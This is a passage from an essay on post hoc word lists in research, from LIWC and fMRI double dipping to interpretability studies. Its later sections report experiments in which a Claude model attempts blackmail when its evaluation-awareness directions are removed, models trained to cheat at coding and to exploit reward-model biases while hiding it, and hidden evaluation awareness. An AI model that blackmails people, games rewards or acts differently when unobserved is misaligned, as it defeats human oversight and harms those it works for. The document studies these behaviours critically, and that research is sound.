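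A researcher who tests a model on new conversations could make the same mistake as the Bible code study, which fixed its list of rabbis but left open which names to use for them. She might choose the word "fake" in January but not decide until March whether "fak", "Fake" and the Chinese equivalents count.

### Anger in the pager messages of September 11

In the next case, nobody adjusted the word list to the data. In 2009 WikiLeaks published messages that people and machines had sent to American pagers around the attacks of September 11, 2001. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Sadness, fear, anger* puts the collection at 573,000 records from more than 85,000 pagers, with 6.4 million words. Three psychologists, Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff, used the messages to track the country's emotions through the day.

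They counted words with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program with word lists for categories such as sadness, anxiety and anger. Because these lists already existed, the psychologists could not have written them to suit the messages. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Anger trumped terror on 9/11*, they divided the period from 6:45 in the morning to 12:44 that night into more than 200 blocks, which makes each about five minutes long. Sadness and anxiety stayed fairly steady, while anger rose throughout the day.

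Pury (2011), who studies courage, found the problem by accident and reported it in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*. Back and colleagues had known that the data were full of technical codes, and had tried to exclude them by counting only words that LIWC recognised. But computers also send messages made of ordinary words. Pacific Standard's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed* reports that 36 per cent of the anger words came from almost identical automatic instructions to reboot a machine. Each contained the word "critical", which LIWC counted as anger.

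Whether a share of 36 per cent explains a rise depends on when the messages went out. Suppose people write 640 of 1,000 anger words at a constant rate, 320 in each half of the day. If the machine sends 60 of the other 360 in the first half and 300 in the second, the totals are 380 and 620. Anger appears to rise by 63 per cent, although nobody has become angrier.

The LIWC score can rise as the day goes on even if the machine sends no more messages, because LIWC results are usually percentages of all words and so also depend on how much everyone else is writing. Ten automatic "criticals" make up 0.1 per cent of a busy block of 10,000 words, but 0.5 per cent of a quiet late-night block of 2,000.

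Back, Küfner and Egloff responded in the same journal with *Automatic or the people?* (2011), a two-page article on the anger result and its lessons for work with large digital data sets. Pacific Standard reports that they conceded the original study was seriously flawed. Pury's finding removes the main evidence for a steady rise in anger, but it is no reason to think that Americans were calm, because the remaining 64 per cent of the anger words came from other messages.

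One frequent word, "critical", dominated the count. The refund researcher's "but" could do the same, though removing function words would not have removed "critical", which is a content word. Fresh data would not have helped if the same machine had still been sending alerts, just as it would not help with differences in grammar. A table of hits by individual word would have shown the problem at once, because anyone who saw "critical" far ahead of "hate" and "annoyed" would have wanted to read some of the messages.

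### "Negative" words in company reports

A ready-made list can also misclassify many words at once. Finance researchers measure the tone of a company's report by counting negative words, and they often took those words from the Harvard Dictionary, a list developed outside finance. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, checked the list against a large sample of 10-Ks, the annual reports that American companies file with the securities regulator, from 1994 to 2008. They found that almost three-fourths of its negative words are not typically negative in finance. A "liability" on a balance sheet, for example, is something that the company owes.

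If the same proportion holds in a particular report, 75 of every 100 words counted as negative don't indicate tone, and they can dilute or inflate the count as function words do. If the bad news doubles the next year, the count rises only from 100 to 125, and heavier borrowing could raise it by the same amount without any bad news.

The main fault is again that common words dominate the total, this time because their meaning changes with the setting. To fix this, Loughran and McDonald made a new list of negative words for finance, along with five other lists, and linked the lists to trading volume, fraud and share returns after filings, among other things.

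Researchers who write a new list regain the freedom that a ready-made one had removed. Someone who reads annual reports to learn how accountants use "liability" is only learning what the word means. If she also checks which words preceded a fall in the share price and keeps those, her list is post hoc for those prices. Researchers who adapt a dictionary of human deception to a language model's readouts must likewise separate what words mean in the readouts from which words appear with the outcome they are testing.

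### Brain regions chosen by the result

Brain researchers choose locations in the brain rather than words. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. To study anxiety, a team might scan 16 people, give them a questionnaire, and calculate how strongly each voxel's activity correlates with their answers. The team then has to decide which voxels to report.

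Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that prominent studies often reported correlations above 0.8. They considered this higher than the measures allow. A measure's reliability is how well it agrees with itself when repeated, on a scale from 0 to 1, and under the usual assumptions it limits the correlation that one can expect to observe:

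$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{brain}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{questionnaire}}}$$

With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, for instance, even a perfect relationship between the brain and the trait would produce a correlation of only about 0.75. Chance can push a single result above this limit, but should not do so regularly.

Selecting voxels by their correlation with anxiety can produce a high average correlation even if none of them is related to it. With 16 people, a correlation above 0.71 occurs by chance about once in a thousand voxels, so about ten of 10,000 independent voxels will pass that threshold. If the team averages only those ten correlations, the result must be above 0.71. In a new group of people, the same ten voxels' correlations would average about zero.

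In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) describe the general problem of using the same data to select something and then to analyse it, which they call "double dipping". The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge presents one of their simulations, in which a brain region responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. The researchers defined the region by selecting voxels that responded more to A than to D. In the same data, the region then seemed to respond more to A than to B, with a p-value below 0.01. When they selected the region using independent data, this false difference disappeared.

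They had never selected voxels for a difference between A and B. But random noise that raised a voxel's response to A made it more likely to be chosen, while noise that raised its response to B did not. Word lists can produce the same error. If the refund researcher keeps words that are more common in misleading refund answers than in honest ones, those misleading answers will tend to score higher on her list than misleading answers about deliveries, even if the model conceals just as much in both.

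Kriegeskorte and colleagues call these practices "widespread" in their field. Methods sections rarely gave enough detail to show whether a study had used them, so Vul and colleagues sent questions to the researchers. The Psychologist reports that their survey covered 54 studies, found through a non-exhaustive search. Vul and colleagues concluded that many of the reported correlations were probably spurious.

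Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, replied that this misdescribes the standard method. On their account, a search of the whole brain is a single test, in which the researcher calculates a correlation for every voxel, applies a threshold that should be strict enough for the number of voxels, and reports which ones pass. Graphs of the selected voxels describe that result and are not a second test. They argue that the survey asked only about the plotting, so it could not show whether anyone had made an invalid inference. They ran a simulation in which samples of typical size rarely produced large correlations without a real effect. They acknowledge that selection biases the estimates upwards, but calculate from Vul and colleagues' figures that the bias is only about 0.12. They also dispute the assumptions behind the theoretical limit.

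Both sides have a point. If the threshold accounts for the number of voxels, the search can show that a relationship exists somewhere, even though the same data are used to find where. But an estimate of the relationship's strength from the selected voxels will usually be too high. In the example above, a threshold that one voxel in a thousand passes by chance is much too lenient for 10,000 voxels, so the result would not be reliable evidence that a relationship exists or of how strong it is.

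Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agrees that many correlations are grossly inflated but mainly blames small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4. With 16 people and a one-in-a-thousand threshold, a study will report the correlation only if its estimate is above 0.71, which is far too high. With 100 people, the estimate needs to be above only about 0.31, so most estimates will pass without being inflated by chance. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the inflation worse.

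In a reply to their critics, Vul and colleagues now distinguished two errors, according to Discover's *the voodoo strikes back*. The first, measuring an effect in the same data used to select it, was common but probably less serious. The second was a mistake in setting the threshold, which they considered close to fatal but had found in only two papers so far. They also said they knew of no paper they had wrongly accused.

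The brain scan studies went wrong by using the same data to select and to measure. This can happen even when nobody decides what any word means, because a computer can do all the selecting by a fixed rule. The refund researcher got 18 to 0 this way.

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager's defence of the single test suggests that she could have tested each of her 200 candidate words separately on those readouts, requiring a p-value below 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. None of the 18 words would pass, since each appeared on one side only, which is no more evidence than a single coin toss. In the earlier example with 100 conversations of each kind, the word with the most uneven split by chance, 16 to 4, has a p-value of about 0.006 and also fails, while a word at 90 to 5 would pass easily.

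## Word lists in interpretability studies

When a word list comes from a set of readouts, counting its words in those same readouts is worthless as evidence, but the list can still be used in an experiment. Interpretability researchers have taken their words from readouts, a model's written reasoning, earlier papers and their own sense of what fits. Some have counted the words, and others have used them to change a model's behavior.

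### Two words for evaluation awareness

A model has evaluation awareness if it recognises that someone is testing it. The score for this in the J-lens paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compares "fictional" and "simulation" with a hundred control nouns such as "recipe" and "guitar":

$$E = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\left[\frac{1}{2}\sum_{w \in S}\log p_\ell(w) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{c \in C}\log p_\ell(c)\right]$$

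Here $S$ contains the two words, $C$ the control nouns and $L$ the middle layers. $p_\ell$ is the probability that the J-lens assigns to a token at layer $\ell$. With natural logarithms, a rise of 2 means the two words have become about seven times as probable relative to the nouns, and a rise of 3 means about 20 times.

Gurnee and colleagues call the score a proof of concept and don't explain how they picked the two words. Both words also appear on a longer list that they drew from readouts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail test. They checked the score on a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, so most of the checks used fresh data even if the words came from that list. The exception is a blackmail evaluation, which they ran on both models.

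In one check, Gurnee and colleagues compared the score with a natural-language autoencoder, a separate method that turns an internal state into a written description. They looked at about 94,000 positions where Opus 4.6 was about to reply. At 198 of these, the description included a statement that the situation was a test, but the model's output did not. They scored these 198 flagged positions and 594 unflagged ones. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen flagged position scores higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one, was 0.853. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

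That is a good result for two words, but too many of the score's alarms would be false for it to be useful as an alarm. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.853 means that about 58 per cent of flagged positions would exceed a cut-off that 10 per cent of unflagged positions exceed. Among the 792 positions in the sample, that gives about 115 correct alarms and 59 false ones. Among all 94,000, the correct alarms stay at 115 while the false ones rise to about 9,400, so only about one alarm in 80 would be correct.

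The autoencoder may also be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues call it "potentially unreliable" when they use it as a standard elsewhere in the paper. The autoencoder and the J-lens both interpret the same internal states, so the two methods could agree because their results contain the same errors.

The other checks repeat experiments from the study that introduced the autoencoder, using the same transcripts and sets of test prompts, which left less room to pick favourable material. One check uses steering, adding a chosen direction to a model's internal states while it runs. The direction came from pairs of prompts that presented the same content either as a test or as an ordinary conversation. Steering towards "test" raised the score on all six sets of prompts and steering the other way lowered it, so the score responds to a change in the model's state. Some of the rise may have come from the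 text itself, because the score was measured at positions inside the steered answers, which may have talked more about tests.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared eleven sets of test prompts with versions rewritten to look like real use. The average score fell on all eleven sets, and the fall was statistically significant on eight. If the rewriting had no effect and the sets were independent, all eleven averages would fall only about once in 2,000 times.

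The comparison with real use was less clear. Of 16 evaluations, 12 scored higher on average than Anthropic's internal coding sessions, and 10 scored higher than its internal chat conversations. The highest-scoring evaluations were two to three units above real use. The score therefore tracks artificiality fairly well on average, but a low score doesn't show that a model has failed to notice a test.

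### Removing the words instead of counting them

In the blackmail test, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. Gurnee and colleagues collected the tokens that reached the J-lens top 20 anywhere in six versions of this scenario. They kept 28 that they judged to refer unambiguously to the scenario being artificial, including "fake", "mock", "benchmark" and the fragment "experi".

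The list is post hoc for those six prompts, and the paper openly describes how the researchers made it. But they removed the J-lens directions for the listed tokens from the model's middle layers, rather than counting the tokens, and ran each prompt 30 times. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs with the directions removed, compared with none of 180 without the removal. If the runs were independent and the removal made no difference, all 13 attempts would occur in the runs with the removal about once in 10,000 times.

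Choosing the words from the readouts could not have guaranteed this result. In the earlier notation, a count on the same readouts is $H(y, S(y))$, where the list $S$ depends on the readouts $y$. The experiment measures something else:

$$\Delta = P(\text{blackmail} \mid S(y)\ \text{removed}) - P(\text{blackmail} \mid \text{nothing removed})$$

The list still depends on $y$, but both probabilities come from the model's behavior in new runs. If the 28 directions were unrelated to blackmail, a better choice of words could have produced a difference only by chance or by damaging the model in some general way.

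Removing directions could damage the model in general, which is a reason to compare the altered model with one that has lost 28 unrelated directions, as well as with the unaltered model. Gurnee and colleagues make similar comparisons in other experiments, for instance by comparing the effect of disabling the parts they are studying with that of disabling random parts. In the blackmail experiment, they compare the altered model only with the unaltered one. However, the altered model argued coherently and in most runs refused blackmail on ethical grounds, which makes general damage a less likely explanation.

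They also report that the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. This is weaker evidence about awareness than the blackmail result. A J-lens direction is defined as one that makes the model more likely to say a certain word, so removing the directions for "fake", "scenario" and "simulation" should reduce how often the model says that a scenario is fake, even if it still recognises that it is. There is no similar reason to expect the removal to make the model attempt blackmail.

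### Deception, reward and "BUT"

The same paper does count words elsewhere. One experiment compares four stages of a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. The baseline had no cheating in its training. The second stage added training on invented documents about ways to cheat, the third added practice on coding tasks, and the fourth added safety training. For 40 ordinary coding requests, Gurnee and colleagues counted "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants in the J-lens top ten at the start of the answer. When they forced the answer to begin with "I", they found many of these words in all three later stages and essentially none in the baseline.

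They call the vocabulary fixed but don't say whether they chose it before reading these readouts. All five words appear in an example readout that they print, as one would expect whether the list was sensible or copied from the readouts. Still, selection alone is unlikely to explain the whole result. A word picked because it came up by luck should not keep coming up across dozens of prompts in three versions of the model while staying absent from the fourth.

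The meaning of the words is less certain. Gurnee and colleagues take them as a sign of deceptive intent, but they were already common when the model had only been trained on documents about cheating and had not yet practised it. Training on many documents about fraudulent code may lead a model to associate coding with "fake" and "fraud". Counting the words can't distinguish this association from an intention to deceive. Removing them and checking whether the model cheats less would be more informative.

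In another experiment, the word list left much less room for choice. A different team had trained a model to please reward models, the automated graders used in its training, by exploiting their biases, and to hide that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues looked for "reward" and "bias" in the model's top 25 tokens. Both words appeared on all three kinds of prompt, even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and neither appeared in a version of the model without the hidden goal. The two words come almost directly from the description of the goal, so it hardly matters when they were chosen. But an investigator who didn't know the goal would have had to notice them among "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

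Gurnee and colleagues also asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply, using the option it had rejected. Just after that, the function word "BUT", in capitals, came up strongly in the J-lens. It was much weaker when the reply began with the preferred option, a false statement, or a choice that made no sense for an imagined person. It was also much weaker in the same model before its training as an assistant.

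These comparisons make the general frequency of "but" an unlikely explanation, since the readouts come from closely matching places in short replies. Gurnee and colleagues report "BUT" both separately and together with other words of conflict, so readers can see that "despite" and "although" also came up after false statements. They interpret "BUT" as an unvoiced objection, because the model went on to argue for the option it had been given in 88 per cent of cases. However, an argument for one option often concedes something to the other, so "BUT" could also reflect preparation for an ordinary concession.

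### Falsity words in English and Chinese

Sutradhar and Roger wanted to make a model believe any false statement they placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, on documents that treat such statements as true. Afterwards, the model often used new false statements as if they were its own knowledge, but it might have done so without believing them. To test this, they counted words related to falsity among the J-lens's top ten tokens while the model answered, and averaged the counts over layers 16 to 28 of its 36 layers.

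The list covers a fairly broad range of meanings. Nine of its 15 English terms mean roughly "false" or "mistaken", but the other six are forms of "confuse" and "misunderstand", which can appear when a question is merely unclear. The list also has 35 Chinese terms, because this model's readouts mix the two languages. The Chinese terms extend to contradiction, denial, forgery and myth.

Sutradhar and Roger say that they "mined" the Chinese terms from the model's own reasoning. They don't say which reasoning, so readers can't tell whether they mined and scored the same material. If they collected the terms from unrelated texts, they were only learning how the model expresses falsity, much as the finance researchers learned what "liability" means in annual reports. If they collected them while the original model was rejecting the same false statements, the list would fit that model especially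 well. The original model's count would then be too high, and the drop after training would look too large.

But the results are too lopsided for this to matter much. The table shows the average number of falsity words among the top ten tokens at the end of the tagged statement, before the model starts to answer.

| Model | Statement in the tag | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
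| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on one false statement | The same statement | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false statement | Other false statements | 0.324 |
| Trained on many false statements | A new false one | 0.013 |
| Trained on many false statements | A true one | 0.010 |

If a fifth of the original model's hits came from Chinese terms that suited these particular statements, its count on fresh statements would be about 0.43 instead of 0.534. That is still more than 30 times the count for the model trained on many statements.

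The comparisons in the table also address some other explanations. The original model gives almost no falsity words for true statements, so the words are not just a reaction to the tag. The models trained on one statement still give many falsity words for other false statements, so training on invented documents does not remove such words altogether. Sutradhar and Roger had fitted their lens to the original model, and it might not have worked on the trained ones, so they fitted a new lens to each trained model and got nearly the same result.

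A further control makes the result harder to interpret. It used false statements from an existing collection, with and without the tag in the prompt. Without the tag, the original model averaged 1.74 falsity words and the trained models only 0.31 to 0.34. Training had therefore removed about four-fifths of the falsity words even without the tag that was supposed to make the models believe the statements. With the tag, the trained models' count was practically zero. The models may have come to believe tagged statements, or training may have made falsity words rarer in general and rarest after a tag.

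A count of unrelated words would help here, but Sutradhar and Roger don't report one. The count for true statements can't replace it, because it was already near zero in the original model and could hardly have fallen even if training had pushed all sorts of words out of the top ten.

They also checked the count against behaviour. In conversations about 80 false statements, they had a user contradict the model twice. The original model stuck to the false statement in 0.6 per cent of conversations, and two trained models did so in 47 and 55 per cent. Across models, fewer falsity words went with firmer belief. Within the 47 per cent model, the correlation between a statement's count and how often the model stuck to it was only 0.03. Within the 55 per cent model, which had received extra training not to cite the tag, it was −0.37. The list separates the original model from the trained ones very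 well, but that doesn't mean it can be used to identify which particular statements a trained model believes.

### Twenty-two scores and a known answer

A word list would be easier to judge if researchers knew what the model had recognised on each prompt. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print "§" in its answer when it takes a prompt for a test. They then asked whether they could use the model's internal states to predict the "§" before it appeared.

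They built 22 scores from the J-lens. Some used the two words from the original J-lens paper and a reconstruction of its hundred control nouns. Others used one to three spellings of "evaluation" or "deployment", or longer lists for each idea. They used each list's score alone, subtracted the control nouns' score, or subtracted the deployment words' score from the evaluation words' score. They chose the layers by converting the original paper's band to the depth of their own model, without using the "§" labels.

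The best position was just before the model starts to reason. The table gives the AUC at that position for the original two-word score and for the best of the 22, which subtracts the long deployment list from the long evaluation list.

| Prompts | Two words minus control nouns | Long lists, evaluation minus deployment |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (messages from real users) | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.54 | 0.78 |
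| EvalAwareBench (varied signs of a test) | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Triggers (hypothetical scenarios) | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The score was no better than chance on Triggers, but someone who had tried it only on WildChat could have reported a useful detector. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of their methods reliably recovers the label.

They picked the best of 242 combinations (22 scores at 11 positions) after seeing the results. Here, choosing afterward supports their conclusion, because even the best combination did not work on all four sets of prompts.

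They also tested linear probes, which look for a direction in the internal states that separates two groups of examples, and compared them with twelve neutral directions. At the same position, the 95th percentile of the neutral directions had a median AUC of 0.69 across the four sets, while the best real probe had a median of 0.66. These figures are for probes rather than word lists, but they suggest that an AUC in this range is not very hard to reach by chance.

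An accident of wording produced much more extreme scores on the BBH problems. Every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the "§" sign with an AUC of 0.973. At the first word, a model has not yet read the problem, so its internal state is the same for every prompt that begins with that word. Yet the long lists had an AUC of 0.975 there. The two-word score had an AUC of 0.022, which also separates the groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. The long lists seemed to show that the model recognised a test and the two-word score that it didn't, but both were only distinguishing "Answer" from "Make". Donnelly and colleagues point out the problem and warn that these scores mean little beyond BBH.

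This test may also somewhat understate how well "fictional" and "simulation" work. The sign appeared mostly where the untrained model would have written that a prompt looked like an exam question. It was slightly less common where that model would have written that someone might be testing its behaviour. "Fictional" describes a staged blackmail plot much better than a multiple-choice question. The two-word score's poor result here is therefore compatible with its better result in the original paper, but the poor result shows that the score doesn't measure evaluation awareness in general.

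### What steering can add

In 2026, another team studying Qwen3.6-27B began with a pattern they noticed in J-lens output. On ambiguous lines of poetry, four Chinese phrases kept appearing, each a single token in this model. Three mean roughly "what does this mean" and one means "this sentence". The phrases often appeared just before "poem" or "song", and they mostly disappeared if the prompt began with "A poem:". The team suspected that they marked an attempt to identify the kind of text in the prompt.

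The researchers steered the model away from the four phrases and checked whether it still understood puns, continued rhymes and responded to hints about wordplay. Counting the phrases in more poems would have shown only that they accompany ambiguous text. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unaltered model explained the pun on "beat", while the steered model praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. Steering away from the phrases consistently reduced recognition in all three kinds of prompt, but steering away from random tokens had little or no effect.

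The team chose the prompts by hand, so the result is weak evidence of how often the phrases matter in general. They also set the strength separately for each prompt and direction, using the highest value that still produced coherent answers. They did the same for the random tokens, so this freedom did not obviously favour the four phrases. Random tokens are a fairly easy comparison, though, because they probably have little to do with the text. Comparing the phrases with other tokens that rank high at the same positions would be a harder test.

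They did the same with a Chinese token for "most likely", which came up before the model gave several possible answers. When asked where John went after he ran out of pencils, the model normally listed several places. When they steered it away from the token, it answered that he went to the stationery store. They had a second language model judge whether each answer committed to one option. Steering against a word can make a model avoid the word without changing anything else, and a count of hedging words in the answers would have wrongly registered that as a change in behaviour.

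A case from arithmetic shows that a reading can be right even if its word has no effect. When the team asked for the least common multiple of two numbers, "gcd", for greatest common divisor, appeared in the readouts every time. One way to find the least common multiple is

$$\text{lcm}(a,b) = \frac{a \times b}{\gcd(a,b)}.$$

Changing the J-lens direction for "gcd" did not change the answer. The team then built other directions from the model's average internal state for each value of the divisor. For 27 and 90 the divisor is 9, so the correct answer is 27 × 90 / 9 = 270. Replacing the direction for 9 with the one for 3 could make the model answer 810, which is 27 × 90 / 3. The word "gcd" had therefore pointed to a calculation the model used, although the word's own direction did not control that calculation.

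A failed intervention doesn't refute a reading, because the result can depend on the method. When the team only removed the directions for the four "what does this mean" phrases, as Gurnee and colleagues had done with their 28 tokens, there was generally no effect. Stronger steering, which pushes the model in the opposite direction, did change its answers. The team thinks a J-lens direction only approximates the one the model uses, so removing it leaves part of the real one in place.

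The team then searched for more such tokens automatically. They recorded which tokens reached the top 20 on several hundred samples from each of many datasets, including encyclopaedia articles, maths problems, legal cases and coding sessions. A language model proposed candidates and guessed what each one indicated. Filters then removed candidates that were rare or easy to predict from the text. Only a handful survived, fewer than the team had hoped. They think a major reason is that the J-lens can only identify ideas that have their own token. The striking cases came from a very large number of readouts and are not typical of them.

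The refund researcher could run a similar experiment. Suppose the model gives misleading answers in 30 of 100 new conversations. She removes the directions for "fake", "hidden" and her other content words, and the count falls to 12. When she instead removes the same number of unrelated directions, it falls only to 28. That would be much better evidence than her 18 to 0, even though she took the words from readouts. She would have to leave out "but", because removing its direction might change how the model builds sentences, and a model that avoids contrasts may give different answers for reasons unrelated to concealment.

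She still couldn't conclude that the model conceals things. The experiment would show that these directions affect misleading answers, but calling what they have in common "concealment" would still be her interpretation. If the directions mainly help the model imagine false details, removing them would also make misleading answers rarer. She could test this by removing them and asking the model for a short story. If it has lost only a tendency to conceal, it should still be able to invent one.

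### Labels that fit only the examples

Some words can support opposite readings. In forum discussions of J-lens output, people have taken "absolutely" as a sign of assent in one case and of denial in another, since it can lead to "absolutely yes" or "absolutely not". Either reading may be right in its own case. But if a reader chooses between them after seeing the model's answer, "absolutely" will fit every answer and can't be evidence for any of them.

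The same thing can happen when researchers name a part of a model after the texts to which it responds most strongly. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described what they called an interpretability illusion in BERT, a language model from Google. The sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron seemed to share a clear theme in one dataset but a different theme in another. This happened partly because each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences.

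A neuron might respond equally strongly to dates and to insults. In an encyclopaedia with 5,000 dates and no insults, its ten strongest examples would all be dates. Anyone who called it a "date neuron" and tested the name on more pages of the encyclopaedia would keep confirming it. Those pages would count as fresh data under the usual definition, but only text containing insults, such as angry letters, would reveal the mistake.

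Later work on sparse autoencoders, programs that split internal states into features, has a similar problem because researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature that responds to hoaxes and April Fools' science papers, and also to the blackmail scenario. Its top texts were about neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and a measurement of the expansion of the universe, so "technical writing" would have been a natural name for it. But when they put the feature's direction through the J-lens, the top tokens included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious".

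"Fabricated content" is also a name that somebody chose after reading a short list of words, and that list included "legitimate". Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested the name by suppressing the feature in the blackmail scenario. The model then said it was in a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50. Someone who had named the feature "technical writing" would not have expected this drop.

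## Fixing the list in advance and testing it on fresh data

The refund researcher began with twelve words and an expected score of 1.2 to 1.2. By adding, dropping and reinterpreting words as she read, she could reach 17.2 to 1.7 even if the model concealed nothing. Pre-registration would have prevented this by requiring her to make a dated, unalterable record of the hypothesis, the measures and the analysis before seeing the results.

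Once she has recorded the list, the readouts can no longer influence it, so her score changes from $H(y, S(y))$ back to $H(y, S)$. If she also records the cut-off, layers, positions and scoring method, the 48 possible scores become one. Her false alarm rate then returns to 5 per cent, if the test is otherwise sound. Most of the philosophers who disagree about timing could accept this, because a list fixed this way could have failed the test.

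The record removes only the choices it covers. If she registers a plan to "count concealment words in the middle layers", she can still decide everything else in March, much as the Bible code team could decide what to call each rabbi.

### A model entry

Suppose she wants to test her suspicion on new conversations. Her entry could look like this.

| Decision | What she writes down |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Just before a misleading answer about a refund, the readouts contain more concealment words than just before an honest one. |
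| Words | Fake, hidden, secret, conceal, disguise, mask, pretend, withhold, evade, deceive, mislead |
| Word forms | With or without a capital or a leading space, plus endings such as "-ed" and "-ing", if the result is a single token. No fragments such as "fak". A file gives the number of every token that counts. |
| Languages | English, plus the first Chinese translation of each word in a named dictionary, if it is a single token |
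| Function words | None on the list. She deletes the stop words in a saved file from the full ranking before taking the top ten, and reports "but" and "not" separately. |
| Readouts | J-lens, from a saved copy; top 10; layers 20 to 40 of 60; the last token before the answer |
| Score | How many of the eleven words appear at least once in these 21 readouts. Repeats, variants and translations of a word count once. |
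| Control | 200 pairs, each with one misleading and one honest answer to questions of the same topic, style and length. She forms the pairs before computing any readouts. |
| Exclusions | Refusals, and answers on which two judges disagree about whether they mislead. She reports how many pairs she loses. |
| Check on the method | On 50 other prompts that openly tell the model to keep a secret, a listed word must appear in at least 40. Otherwise there is no verdict. |
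| Counts as support | The misleading answer scores higher in at least 65 per cent of the pairs with unequal scores. |
| Counts against | It scores higher in 55 per cent or fewer. |
| No verdict | Anything in between, or fewer than 60 unequal pairs |

She can work out how this test will behave before collecting any readouts. Suppose 100 pairs have unequal scores. If concealment words are equally likely to favour either answer, the result will reach 65 per cent in only about one study in 570, and it will count against her hypothesis in about 86 per cent of studies. If the misleading answer has a 70 per cent chance of scoring higher in each such pair, she will find support about 88 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the two kinds of answer are well matched.

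She then saves the entry, the token file, the lens and the scoring code, and computes a SHA-256 hash of each file. Each hash is a string of 64 characters that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. She deposits the files and hashes with a public registry such as the Open Science Framework, which adds a date that she can't change.

A hash alone doesn't prove when a researcher wrote the list, because she could edit the file later and compute a new hash. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), a study of whether small models represent an object's name after reading its description, froze its plan and files with SHA-256 hashes on 12 November 2026 but used no outside registry, as the paper openly states. Readers can check the files against the hashes, but they have to take the author's word for the date.

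A hash also doesn't show how many other lists the researcher hashed. If she registers fifty lists privately and publishes only the one that succeeds, she has still chosen her list after seeing the results. A registry helps with this only if it eventually makes every entry public, including the lists that failed.

### What happened when medical trials had to register

Medicine has much more experience with registration. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements against heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, when investigators had to name that outcome in a public registry beforehand, only 2 (8 per cent) did.

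In 12 of the 25 later trials, the investigators reported a significant improvement on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If they had been free to make that measure the main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials could have counted as successes, which is close to the rate in the earlier trials.

This fits the idea that earlier investigators had switched outcomes, but it doesn't prove it, because other things also changed around 2000. Heart patients were already getting better standard treatment, for example, which left less for a new drug to improve. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry funding nor the use of placebos explained the fall. But registration came in at about the same time for everyone, so comparing the two periods can't separate the effect of registration from that of everything else.

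Registration also doesn't guarantee that investigators report what they registered. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked the trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They found that 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies that required a letter of correction. On average, the articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned main outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes per trial without declaring them. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters.

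COMPare doesn't show why the investigators changed their outcomes, or how often a change turned a failure into a success. Some may have had good medical reasons. Checking a word-list study should be much easier, because a reader can compare the token file's hash with the one in the registry and run the deposited code.

Registered Reports go a step further by moving peer review before data collection. Reviewers assess the question and the method, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. They found that 96 per cent of the ordinary articles reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of the Registered Reports.

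The gap combines several effects. Registered Reports make it harder to adjust the analysis, but they also stop journals from rejecting a study because it found nothing, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. Of the 71 Registered Reports, 41 were replications, which people often carry out because they distrust the original. Among the other 30, the rate of support was 50 per cent. Isolating the effect of fixing the analysis would require assigning similar studies to the two formats at random. A lower rate of support is also not necessarily better, because weak tests often miss true effects.

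### Registered predictions that failed

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors, which are directions computed from a model's internal states while it works through examples of a task. Adding such a direction to the model's states can make it perform the task without examples. Nadaf reports having predicted, before running any model, a range of accuracy for each of 12 tasks. Four of the tasks came out as follows.

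| Task | Predicted accuracy | Average of six models | Nadaf's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form the plural of a noun | 0.30–0.50 | 0.958 | Falsified |
| Capitalise a word | 0.00–0.05 | 0.473 | Falsified |
| Name a country's capital | 0.40–0.65 | 0.667 | Partly confirmed |
| Reverse the sentiment of a text | 0.00–0.05 | 0.112 | Partly confirmed |

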